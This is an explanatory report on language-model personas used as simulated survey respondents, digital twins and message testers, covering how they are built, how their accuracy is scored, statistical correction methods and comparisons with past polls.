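# Simulated people: the risks of using language-model personas to study or persuade the public

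## How simulated personas are made and what they are used for

A simulated persona is a language model instructed to answer, write or act as a described person. The description can be as short as "You are a socialist" or as long as the transcript of a two-hour interview, and the person can be invented or real. Companies and researchers survey personas and use the results alongside or instead of human answers. Political campaigns test messages on them. Personas can also address the public directly, in conversations or social media posts, sometimes with nothing to show that the speaker is a machine.

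Investors think highly of simulated personas, but pollsters are less sure. Simile, a year-old company in Palo Alto that sells surveys of simulated consumers, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*. Two months later, in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) answered "Not Really" for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and reported especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing how a given persona was built and for what purpose.

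### How a description becomes an answer

A language model continues text by computing a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the words so far. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) give the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. Replacing "come" with "eat" reverses this. A persona description placed before a question likewise makes some answers more likely.

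Here is an invented one, with its question:

> Answer as the following person. You are a 58-year-old woman in a small town in Ohio. You left school at 18, work part-time in a pharmacy, go to church most Sundays and usually vote Republican. How far do you agree that your state should spend more on public buses? Give a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

A model might return 3 on one run and 4 on another, because it draws its answer from a set of probabilities. The number comes from associations the model learned in training between people described like this and opinions about buses, not from asking an actual pharmacy worker in Ohio. The survey company Verasight also combined a persona, a question and response options in its own test, but its personas described real people.

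Silicon sampling means doing this many times over and treating the answers as a survey sample. In the standard procedure, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) sets it out, the researcher counts each call to the model as one draw from the answers that people of that description would give, then adds up the draws. The mix of descriptions matters, because the people who wrote the training text are not a cross-section of any electorate. Argyle and colleagues therefore take the mix from a nationally representative survey and leave only the link between background and opinion to the model:

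$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

Here V is a vote and B is a background. Suppose 40% of voters are under 45, and the model gives them a 60% chance of backing a candidate, against 45% for everyone older. The estimate is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45, or 51%. If the age mix had instead followed a training text in which younger people wrote 70% of the words, the estimate would have been 55.5%. Reweighting removes that error, but it doesn't correct a wrong P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a background. Most of the argument over silicon sampling is about that term.

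Argyle and colleagues, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, coined the phrase "silicon sampling" in a 2022 paper that a journal published in 2023. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and wrote a first-person description for each human participant in several US surveys. In response to complaints that language models were biased, they argued that a single model contains many biases, for and against the same groups, and that the right description picks out the one belonging to a given kind of person. (The comparisons with past surveys cover how well the answers matched and how the claim has fared since.) They did not claim to be able to simulate a specific individual. Economists developed a similar method. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed "Homo silicus", a counterpart to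 Homo economicus, the rational agent of economics textbooks. Researchers give this simulated agent money, preferences and information, then observe what it does. In one simulation they gave GPT-4 political identities from socialist to libertarian and asked whether a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm is acting fairly. For about half the combinations of politics and price, all 100 runs produced the same answer, whereas 100 real people with the same politics would probably have disagreed more. This is called under-dispersion, meaning that simulated answers vary less than real people's do. Computer scientists focused more on the descriptions themselves, trying lists of questions and answers, short biographies and portraits in the second person, and then much longer texts.

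### Four ways to build one

The simplest persona is a short demographic description like the one above. Its builder has to decide which facts to include, and Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) complain in *MetaPersona* that most builders settle this by default. Ideology and party predict votes well, but they are less useful for predicting who will believe a false headline. That also depends on a habit of stopping to think, which a standard list of age, sex and income omits. Ye's group had a model extract variables and relationships from the abstracts of more than 11,000 studies of human subjects, so that builders can look up which traits bear on their question. For demographics, the group draws whole individual records from census data, because drawing age, schooling and marital status separately produces combinations that hardly exist. A simulated population then costs under 50 cents per task,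 though in the group's tests the results varied by topic and model.

Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that just reordering the facts in a short description, without changing the wording, moved estimates for the whole public by double digits.

A longer life story is meant to define the persona more precisely. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had the model write the stories from simple prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", and published about 10,000 of them. One narrator, in their sixties, remembers a childhood of powdered milk mixed with Kool-Aid and a mother who could not resist cheap roses the day before payday. Such a story conveys class, temperament and a way of talking without listing them, but it may well leave out the narrator's party or age. The researchers therefore asked each persona demographic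 questions several times, recorded how often each answer came up, and matched the stories to real survey respondents. The score for a match is the product of the probabilities that the persona gives each of the respondent's demographic answers. If a story's narrator is a woman in 90% of runs, aged 30 to 49 in 60% and a Democrat in 50%, its score for a real Democratic woman of 40 is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.27. The researchers either chose the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score, or gave each respondent the best-scoring story even if it was already matched to someone else.

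Moon and colleagues insist on base models, which have not yet been trained to be helpful assistants. In their experience, assistants produce short, evasive life stories and then give only positive, helpful answers. Most people have access only to assistants, however, and both of the digital-twin projects described below use them. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the stories into multi-turn interviews and adds a second automated pass to check the text. In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026) present a web page that draws on 35,000 stories and lets users with no programming skills choose a target group and write a questionnaire. Each persona's earlier answers stay in the text before the next question, which makes contradictions less likely.

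The model still invents all of that detail, so a life story can make a persona more specific without adding any new facts about the public.

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin from one participant's answers to 500 questions. More than half of the questions came from personality tests, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning, economic preferences, classic experiments on bias, and prices. Participants took about 145 minutes to answer them. The researchers then placed all of this material, about 128,000 characters per person, before each new question.

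Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, instead had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It started from requests such as "Tell me the story of your life" and made up follow-up questions as it went. The average transcript is 6,491 words long. In the latest version of the study, the transcript goes into a prompt for Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, with an instruction to imitate the person. The researchers estimate that the transcript already contains the answer to about one scored survey question in ten, in a reply to something else. For about another four in ten, it gives a basis for inference. For instance, someone who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. Participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys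 and experiments, or about $63,000 in payments alone. That is a lot compared with 50 cents, and it makes sense mainly for a buyer who plans to put many different questions to the same twins.

Descriptions, life stories and transcripts change only the text given to the model, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, illustrates the procedure with a national diet survey. Researchers turn an earlier wave into triplets of question, demographic profile and actual response, then adjust the model's weights to make the real responses more probable. The adjusted model can then generate answers for the next wave from demographics alone. Builders can also combine fine-tuning with twins. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, and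 tested it on the other participants. Training the model this way requires first asking some people the target questions.

### Who uses them, and for what

Most of the money so far is in replacing survey respondents. Yu and colleagues point to rising costs, falling response rates and the difficulty of reaching particular groups; Gligorić puts a four-week survey at $20,000. A simulated respondent, a persona whose answers are used in place of a human's, replies in seconds and never drops out. The customers are mostly large companies. CVS Health, the US pharmacy chain, used 400,000 of Simile's digital twins in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine, Dina reports, and the consultancy Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront are also clients. YouGov (2026), a pollster with large human panels, now promotes its own digital twins. Smaller suppliers include Synthetic Users,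 Artificial Societies and Expected Parrot. Horton and both his co-authors disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot.

Academic users tend to have a more modest aim, which is to pilot a study before running it with people. Gligorić gives the example of choosing between three wordings of a question about eating fruit. Simulated respondents answer all three, the researcher looks for ambiguities, and real people then get the better version. Horton and colleagues also call piloting the most obvious use and say that results about people still need to be confirmed with people. A bad simulation wastes little time in a pilot, but if it replaces the final survey, it puts a false number into a report with no human answers to contradict it. Sellers and researchers both switch between these two uses without distinguishing them, but evidence that personas are good enough for piloting does not show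 that they can replace the survey.

Personas also serve as a trial audience for messages, where the buyer mainly wants to know which version will do best. Personas could all be too enthusiastic and still rank five slogans correctly. PyMC Labs developed one such method with Colgate-Palmolive and tried it on 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the persona reacts in its own words, and software rates the reaction by measuring how close it is to a set of reference statements.

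Political campaigns have begun to take an interest in simulated personas because they offer a focus group of any size and composition without recruiting voters. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team has drawn up rules for when a party should use such a group. Novelli would allow simulated groups for discussing messages in an internal meeting, but not for finding out how voters make sense of politics or for a decision as weighty as joining an alliance. He considers the digital twin the most accurate kind of persona and the most legally fraught, and would have parties use invented personas whose traits match the distribution in the real population.

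Other personas speak to real people. Peng and colleagues mention twins that might negotiate, work or even date on their owner's behalf. A campaign could run a chatbot under its own name that argues with voters one at a time and fits each message to information about the recipient, which is called tailoring. A covert persona is an account or speaker that is run by a language model but passes for a human. Covert personas appeal to operators because one person can run many of them, a job that used to take a staff of writers. A twin that negotiates for its owner must still reflect the owner's preferences, but a campaign's chatbot or a covert persona need not match any particular person. An inaccurate simulated respondent misleads whoever relies on the survey, whereas a persuasive persona influences its listeners directly and can do harm by working exactly as its operator hoped.

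### How researchers score them

The measure of accuracy depends on what the personas are used for. For a poll, the natural measure is topline error, the gap between the simulated and the human result for the whole population. Subgroup error is the same gap for one part of the population, such as young voters. For digital twins, researchers want to know how closely each persona matches its own human, and they usually report individual-level accuracy. They calculate it by dividing the average gap between a persona's answer and its human's by the length of the answer scale, then subtracting the result from one.

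That last score is easy to misread. Suppose four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and one set of personas answers 4 for each of them. A second set gets each person's position relative to the others right, but its answers are all two points too low.

| | Human answer | "Always 4" personas | "Two too low" personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 4 | 2 |
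| Dev | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Individual-level accuracy | | 92% | 67% |
| Correlation across people | | none | 1 |

For the "always 4" personas, the gaps are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. The scale is 6 points long, so the average error is about 8% and accuracy is about 92%. The topline is also exactly right. Yet these personas contain no information about who differs from whom. If Ana and Ben are the young voters, the estimate is half a point too high for the young and half a point too low for the old, and the two errors cancel in the topline.

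Correlation across people catches this. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the personas with higher answers belong to the humans with higher answers. The "two too low" personas score 1. The "always 4" set has no defined correlation because its answers never vary. Real data can come close to the "always 4" case. On one question about feeling a lack of control, Peng and colleagues got 89% accuracy from personas given only demographic facts and 91% from full digital twins, while the correlation rose from about 0.11 to 0.56. They also calculated that random answers would score 63% on their questions, so accuracy is informative only above that level.

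Researchers also use "accuracy" in other senses. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, Park and colleagues count the share of questions on which the simulation picks the same option as the person. By that standard the "always 4" personas get 50%. Some researchers then divide this share by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. Park's participants repeated only 79.5% of theirs after two weeks, so a raw score of 70% becomes 88%. Simile advertises accuracy of 85 to 99%, and a buyer would want to know which of these calculations produced it.

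Persuasion can be measured as a standard deviation (SD) effect, which is the size of an attitude change divided by the normal spread of that attitude among people. If people who saw an advertisement average 4.2, people who did not average 4.0, and answers typically spread about 1 point around the average, the effect is 0.2 SD. Under-dispersion inflates this measure. If a simulated audience shifts by the same 0.2 points but has half the human spread, the effect comes out at 0.4 SD, so the advertisement looks twice as powerful as it is.

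## When a simulated answer can count as evidence: the statistical arguments

All of these scores require human answers for comparison. But buyers of simulations usually want to answer a question that nobody has yet put to people. They therefore need either a reason to expect the personas to be right or a way to allow for their errors.

### The case for expecting good answers

The reason to expect good answers is that the model was trained on text by a huge number of people, who differ in how they talk and in which combinations of opinions they hold. A model that predicts all of this text well must have learned some of those differences, and the right description of a person might lead it to reproduce them.

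Argyle and colleagues call this property algorithmic fidelity. They define it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human groups. They want a model to meet four criteria before social scientists rely on it:

1. Social science Turing test: readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
2. Backward continuity: readers can work out key facts in the persona's description from its answers.
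3. Forward continuity: the answers follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
4. Pattern correspondence: ideas, demographics and behaviour go together in the answers as they do in human data.

They set no numerical thresholds and ask instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. But most of their criteria concern plausibility. In their Turing test, 2,873 raters read short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, and judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be written by humans. A fluent wrong answer would also pass that test. Backward continuity may even favour caricature, since it is easier to guess the party of a stereotyped Republican than of an ordinary one. Only pattern correspondence directly concerns whether a simulated survey gives the right numbers.

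Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept that simulations have serious faults but argue that researchers can fix them. They list five: answers that vary too little, errors about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by processes unlike human ones, and failure in unfamiliar settings. For the first three they propose concrete fixes, such as basing prompts on long interviews or asking the model to predict answers as an expert instead of playing the person. For the last two they mostly recommend better theory, repeated testing and waiting for more capable models. For now, they endorse simulation only for pilots and exploratory work.

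### Why the answers may be wrong

Simulated answers vary less than people's do. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by rewarding the answers that raters prefer, which favours a typical, sensible answer over the range of answers people give. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17. The language models researchers tested almost always chose 19 or 20.

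Simulated answers can also reflect more knowledge than most people have. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran digital twins through classic experiments on bias. One experiment tests whether an arbitrary number shifts people's guesses at how many countries Africa has. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the textbook answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, five of the models produced refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4%. A health department that relied on those twins would underestimate the need for a vaccination campaign.

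Fine-tuning can make simulated answers more varied, but the added variety may not match the real differences between people. Peng's group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) rescored the results in *Item-Mean Surrogates* and found that the spread of answers on a typical question had risen from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the fine-tuned twins captured less of what was distinctive about their own humans' answers to particular questions.

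A demographic label raises a different problem. Few 40-year-old Hispanic men begin a comment by announcing that they are 40-year-old Hispanic men. Anthis and colleagues point out that such a label may steer the model towards other text in which it appears, such as a blog post about race. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite an experiment in which personas answered open questions, including what it is like to have a certain identity. The answers tended to resemble what outsiders expected of the group more than what its members wrote. (Comparisons with past surveys measure how far this flattens groups.)

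Persona labels can also shift errors between questions and groups without reducing them overall. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two models up to eight facts about each American in the World Values Survey and compared the models' answers with and without these personas. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, the personas did not clearly improve accuracy overall, and they made it much worse for a few questions and under-represented groups. Both models were small, so the result is weak evidence about the best current ones. But anyone who checks only the overall score would miss this kind of damage in any model.

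A simulation can look more accurate than it is if the model's training text included the survey's questions and published results, because the model can reproduce those results without being able to predict new ones. Researchers seldom rule this out. Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies comparing models with human subjects and found only three that tested predictions on data the model could not have seen. Only one of those three also asked people to predict the same results. The developers of the largest commercial models do not usually publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on the stated cut-off date and test the models on questions asked after it.

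### Changing one thing changes the rest

A model with good information about the public can still be wrong about what would happen if one thing changed. When a researcher randomly assigns prices to real shoppers, their ages, incomes and past purchases stay the same. A simulated shopper has no past until the model fills one in, and the price in the prompt affects what the model fills in.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to simulate shoppers for 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the normal price. When they raised the price in the prompt, the model also gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date. These guesses are reasonable, since such things go together in real shops, but they ruin the experiment because the product's price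 is no longer the only thing that changes. As the price rose, the simulated shoppers' willingness to buy first rose and then fell, whereas in a survey of about 1,000 Americans it fell.

Spelling out more of the background does not always make simulated answers more realistic. Demographic details helped somewhat. But when Gui and Toubia also stated the competitor's price, simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never bought it if it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, they began with 14 demographic facts and added psychological traits in stages until they had 30 variables. The error fell at first and then rose again, perhaps because mentioning a trait makes the model give it too much weight.

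Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. "The product costs $4" can mean that a researcher set the price at random, or that this shop charges $4. The two readings have different correct answers, so a model that gives one answer to the prompt must be wrong under one of them, however capable it is. They recommend telling the model about the experiment, including the range from which the price was drawn. This reduced the error in every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between simulated and human purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still too large for setting a price. Fine-tuning on human answers about other types of product cut the gap to 13 points, and to 11 when both the training and the test prompts described the experiment.

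The new prompt also tells the model to act as an expert in predicting customers instead of as a customer, so some of the gain may come from the change of role. Anthis and colleagues recommend that change for other reasons.

Zhang and Ma extend the objection to the persona itself. Describing a persona as "65 years old" also implies retirement, poorer health and a different income. A pollster who wants to know what 65-year-olds think should welcome this, since real 65-year-olds differ from the young in these ways. But it is a problem for a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of age, because those other traits could explain the persona's answers.

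### Choosing the simulation that gives the wanted answer

A researcher also has to choose a model, a prompt format and many settings, usually with little reason to prefer one combination over another. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, varied four such choices and obtained 252 ways of simulating the same 85 people. The participants had answered questions about whether people get what they deserve and about their own gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.26 among the humans and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across the simulations.

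Small changes to the simulation's settings could erase or reverse the result. With one set of options, GPT-3.5 put the link at 0.24, which was almost exactly right. Raising its temperature, the setting that makes less likely words more common, from 1 to 1.5 changed the estimate to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave zero. A researcher hoping for a strong link, no link or a reversed one could have defended a simulation that showed it.

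Cummins checked how much the small sample of 85 people mattered by using one random half to estimate the correlation in the other half. The median error was 0.24. The simulations' median error was 0.26, so a typical simulation did about as well as another sample of forty-odd people. This is better than the range suggests, but a reader who sees only one published simulation can't tell whether it is typical.

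Cummins then reran an Argyle study that had asked whether simulated answers to eleven survey items correlate with one another as human answers do. The original correlation between the human and simulated patterns was 0.72. Of 66 alternative versions, 53 produced enough usable output to score, and their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

Picking the version that best matches some human data doesn't always solve this problem. The version that matched best on half of the 85 people missed the human correlation there by only 0.003, but on the other half it gave −0.02 when the true figure was 0.36. The same procedure worked much better in the rerun of Argyle's study, which had 500 respondents and where the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Cummins advises researchers to register their target and measure of success in advance, show results for all the reasonable versions, and choose a version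 on one set of people before testing it on another.

### Looking good enough, or correcting the error

Hullman and colleagues divide the ways of handling these problems into heuristic validation and statistical calibration. In heuristic validation, a researcher shows that simulated and human answers agree in one setting and then trusts the simulation in a related one. This category includes better prompts and fine-tuning, which aim to bring simulated answers close enough to human ones. In statistical calibration, the researcher expects the simulation to be wrong, measures its error on a sample of real people and adjusts the estimate.

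Their case against relying on the first approach draws on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues, who set out when simulated answers can safely replace human ones. The model must not have trained on the questions being studied, and its errors must not distort the averages the analysis depends on. A low overall error does not guarantee the second condition. In the earlier example, the personas that always answered 4 matched the overall average exactly but missed the one-point gap between young and old. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

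A researcher could rule out such errors by comparing the simulated answers with human answers to the same question, but anyone who had those would not need the simulation. Adding personas makes the estimate more precise but does not remove an error they all share. The blog post *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025) points out that simulation has the same weakness as human studies, in which even a huge sample does not correct selection bias.

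Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for many pilot studies and other exploratory work, but they want the statistical correction applied to any number reported as a finding.

### How the correction works

Suppose a pollster interviews 200 randomly chosen people about spending on buses and scores their support from 0 to 100, with an average of 52. The pollster also makes a persona for each of these people and for 20,000 others from the same population. None of the personas use the interview answers. The personas of the 200 interviewees average 60, and those of the other 20,000 average 63.

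The personas are clearly too keen on buses: for the people interviewed, they come out 8 points too high. Even so, the gap between 60 and 63 is informative. It suggests that, by chance, the 200 interviewees are a little less favourable to buses than the public, so the human average should go up somewhat. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n)$$

The first term is the human average over the *n* people interviewed. The bracketed term is the persona average over the *N* others minus the persona average over the interviewees, and λ is a weight. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 52 + 0.5 × 3, or 53.5.

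The personas' enthusiasm does no harm because it appears in both persona averages and cancels. Over many repetitions the bracket averages zero, for any fixed weight and however bad the personas are. What the weight affects is the precision. If *N* is much larger than *n*, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F + \lambda^2\sigma_F^2\right)$$

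where σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the human and persona answers, and *r* is the correlation between them across people. This is smallest when λ = rσ_Y/σ_F. Putting that weight back into the formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2\,(1-r^2)}{n}$$

An ordinary poll of *m* people has a variance of σ_Y²/m. Setting the two equal shows that *n* interviews plus the personas are worth

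$$m = \frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

interviews without them. Broska, Howes and van Loon, in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, derived an effective sample size of this kind for experiments that mix people and simulations. The underlying method goes by the name prediction-powered inference.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the original version of the method, which in effect sets the weight λ to 1, can do worse than the interviews alone. The last column below shows this for personas whose answers vary as much as people's do.

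| Correlation *r* | 200 interviews are worth, with the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

Large tests of digital twins have found a correlation of about 0.2, at which the simulation adds the equivalent of eight interviews. At a correlation of 0.7, it would nearly double the effective sample.

Individual-level accuracy does not appear in the formula. The "always 4" personas were 92% accurate, but they would contribute nothing here, because both persona averages would be 4 and the bracket would always be zero. Giving everyone the same answer can also score well on real data. In four public datasets, Ahn and colleagues found that giving everyone the average human answer to a question was more accurate than the language model.

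The benefit of personas is also limited because people do not always repeat their own answers, and no persona can predict a random change. Ahn and colleagues used a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and estimated that 61% of the variation around each question's average was stable. A persona that predicted all of that stable variation would make an estimate from 200 interviews as precise as one from about 515 interviews alone.

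### What it has gained so far

Measured gains are mostly small. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions alone. Hullman and colleagues also cite a test on two large social surveys in which the gain was at most 14%, with 100 human answers as the reference.

A more encouraging figure comes from randomised trials, where every participant has a real outcome and the model's predictions only help adjust for chance differences between the groups. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports one setting in which this adjustment improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would. By the formula above, a gain of that size needs a correlation of almost 0.6. Language models can use free text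 that a standard statistical adjustment cannot handle, so the method may help most in trials that collect a lot of it.

Personas also tend to be most accurate on questions where people's answers vary little. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found this pattern for personas of Dutch panel members. Personas are least needed for such questions, because a small human sample already gives a precise average.

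Once a pollster has some human answers, ordinary statistics can also be used to predict others. Ahn and colleagues trained a standard regression on other participants' answers to the question, using the same records from which the twins were built. It explained about 15% of the variation around the average, against 5% for the language model. The regression learned from far more than 200 people, so this result may not hold for a small poll. But a pollster with a large sample should try the regression first.

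### What the correction requires

The correction needs a new sample of people from the population being studied who answer the question being studied. If the 200 interviewees are online volunteers, the correction gives a more precise estimate of what online volunteers think. If people who distrust pollsters refuse to take part, and their opinions differ in ways the available facts don't explain, the corrected estimate has the same bias as the ordinary one. Some newer versions can reweight an unrepresentative sample, but this requires knowing how the sample differs from the public.

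The sample must be fresh, meaning that the model was not trained on its answers. Otherwise the personas match the interviewees better than they match everyone else, the bias no longer cancels, and the confidence interval comes out too narrow. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. A pollster who fine-tunes a model on 200 interviews therefore needs other interviews for the correction.

The people who are not asked the new question need personas of the same kind as those who are. Such personas are easy to make from a line of census facts, but harder to make if each is a digital twin built from a two-hour interview. With fewer spare twins, the gain shrinks, and *r*² in the formula becomes *r*²N/(n + N), where n people are asked the question and N are not. Suppose a firm owns 1,052 twins, as many as Park's group built, and puts a new question to 200 of the humans behind them. With a correlation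 of 0.7, the 200 interviews are worth about 332, compared with 392 if the supply of spare twins were unlimited.

Each subgroup also needs its own interviews. If only 20 of the 200 interviewees are young voters, a correction for young voters relies on those 20, and at a correlation of 0.2 it makes them only about as informative as 21 interviews. Correcting the overall estimate does not fix a bad estimate for young voters. It also does not make the personas better copies of their humans. When Zhang and Ma used human data to correct twins' answers to personality questions, the twins' averages matched the humans' averages more closely, but the correlations across people hardly changed.

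Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to measure the error would be just as happy using those data alone. At a correlation of 0.2, the researcher usually would be. A 10% gain might still be worthwhile in an expensive health study where every participant matters.

Some researchers hope to simulate groups that are hard or impossible to interview, such as political elites, small minorities or people in the past. Where no human sample exists, researchers have no data with which to correct the simulated answers, and the case for trusting the personas rests entirely on how accurate they have been for other people and other questions.

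## Comparisons with surveys already taken

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of these personas comes from one inexpensive kind of study. They take a survey that people have already answered, build a persona for each respondent from some of the answers, ask the personas the remaining questions and compare their answers with the respondents' own.

### The early results

Argyle and colleagues compared votes simulated by GPT-3 with those reported in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, for the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They gave the model a few facts about each respondent, including party and ideology, and had it complete a statement about how that person voted. The correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 to 0.94, according to *AI-generated survey data*, a review of such studies. It was highest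 for 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended, so the model cannot simply have reproduced the result from that text.

Votes are easy to predict if you know a person's party. About nine in ten American partisans vote for their own party's presidential candidate, so a rule that assumes they all do would also score well. That rule can't predict how independents vote, and GPT-3 did badly on them too. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of each candidate's overall share. For 2020, GPT-3 gave Donald Trump about 47% of the vote, but 41% of the respondents had voted for him.

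In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) studied feelings instead of votes. The same election survey asks people to rate how warmly they feel towards various groups, from 0 to 100. They had ChatGPT adopt the respondents' personas and rate 11 such groups. Its average ratings were close to the human ones, but its individual ratings varied less.

The larger problem appeared when the researchers used the ratings as a political scientist would, to estimate how feelings depend on personal characteristics. A regression coefficient gives the difference in warmth that goes with, say, attending church, among people who are otherwise alike. About 48% of the coefficients from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those, or roughly 15 in every 100 coefficients overall, had the opposite sign. With enough simulated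 answers even a small difference becomes statistically significant, so the 48% may overstate the problem. The reversed signs are more serious, because an analyst could report that churchgoers feel cooler towards a group when they feel warmer.

### Pew's test of digital twins

Models newer and better than the ChatGPT of 2023 might have solved these problems. In September 2026, Smith and five colleagues at Pew published a test of whether digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls. They gave the twins profiles of background information, compared several aspects of the answers, including certainty and factual knowledge, and examined how the results varied by AI model. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

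Two further patterns help explain what went wrong. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The first pattern makes the public look more divided and the second more united, but both would follow if each persona tended to give the most typical answer for someone of its description.

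Suppose half the voters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and 70% of Democrats but only 30% of Republicans favour a new policy. If every persona gives its party's majority answer, the results look like this:

| | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats in favour | 70% | 100% |
| Republicans in favour | 30% | 0% |
| Topline | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between the parties | 40 points | 100 points |

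The topline is exactly right because the two errors cancel, but a campaign that looked at the breakdown by party would give up on Republicans, even though 30% of them agree with it. If 60% of each party favoured some other policy, the same personas would show 100% support in both parties, and the topline would be 40 points too high. The same flaw can therefore leave the topline accurate on one question and far off on another, depending on whether the groups disagree.

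Real models are less extreme than this, and the habit is probably not the only cause of Pew's results, since it doesn't explain why they are worse for Republicans in particular. One possible reason is that a persona only partly overrides an assistant's own leanings. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues asked language models questions from Pew surveys and found that training on human feedback moved the models' answers further from those of the general public and towards those of liberal, well-educated people. Those models are old too, so this explanation is a guess when applied to the twins of 2026.

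Pew has a stake in the result, since it conducts polls and believes that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion. But it published its prompts and the full list of variables in its profiles, which makes it easier for a sceptic to repeat the test.

### Opinions that fit together too neatly

The habit of giving the typical answer also affects how opinions go together. The example above could include a second policy with the same 70–30 split, with people's views on the two policies unrelated within each party. The correlation between the two views would then be only 0.16 among people, because many Democrats would favour one policy and oppose the other. Among the personas it would be 1, so a persona's view of the first policy would always predict its view of the second.

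Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, gave demographic personas to 28 language models and compared the answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey. For each model, they calculated the correlation between every pair of attitudes, then the share of the total variation that a single underlying dimension could explain. This dimension is called the first principal component, and in politics it often resembles a left–right scale. If the 52 attitudes were unrelated, the share would be 1/52, or about 2%. It would be about 18% if every pair had a correlation of 0.16, and 100% if all the attitudes were perfectly correlated.

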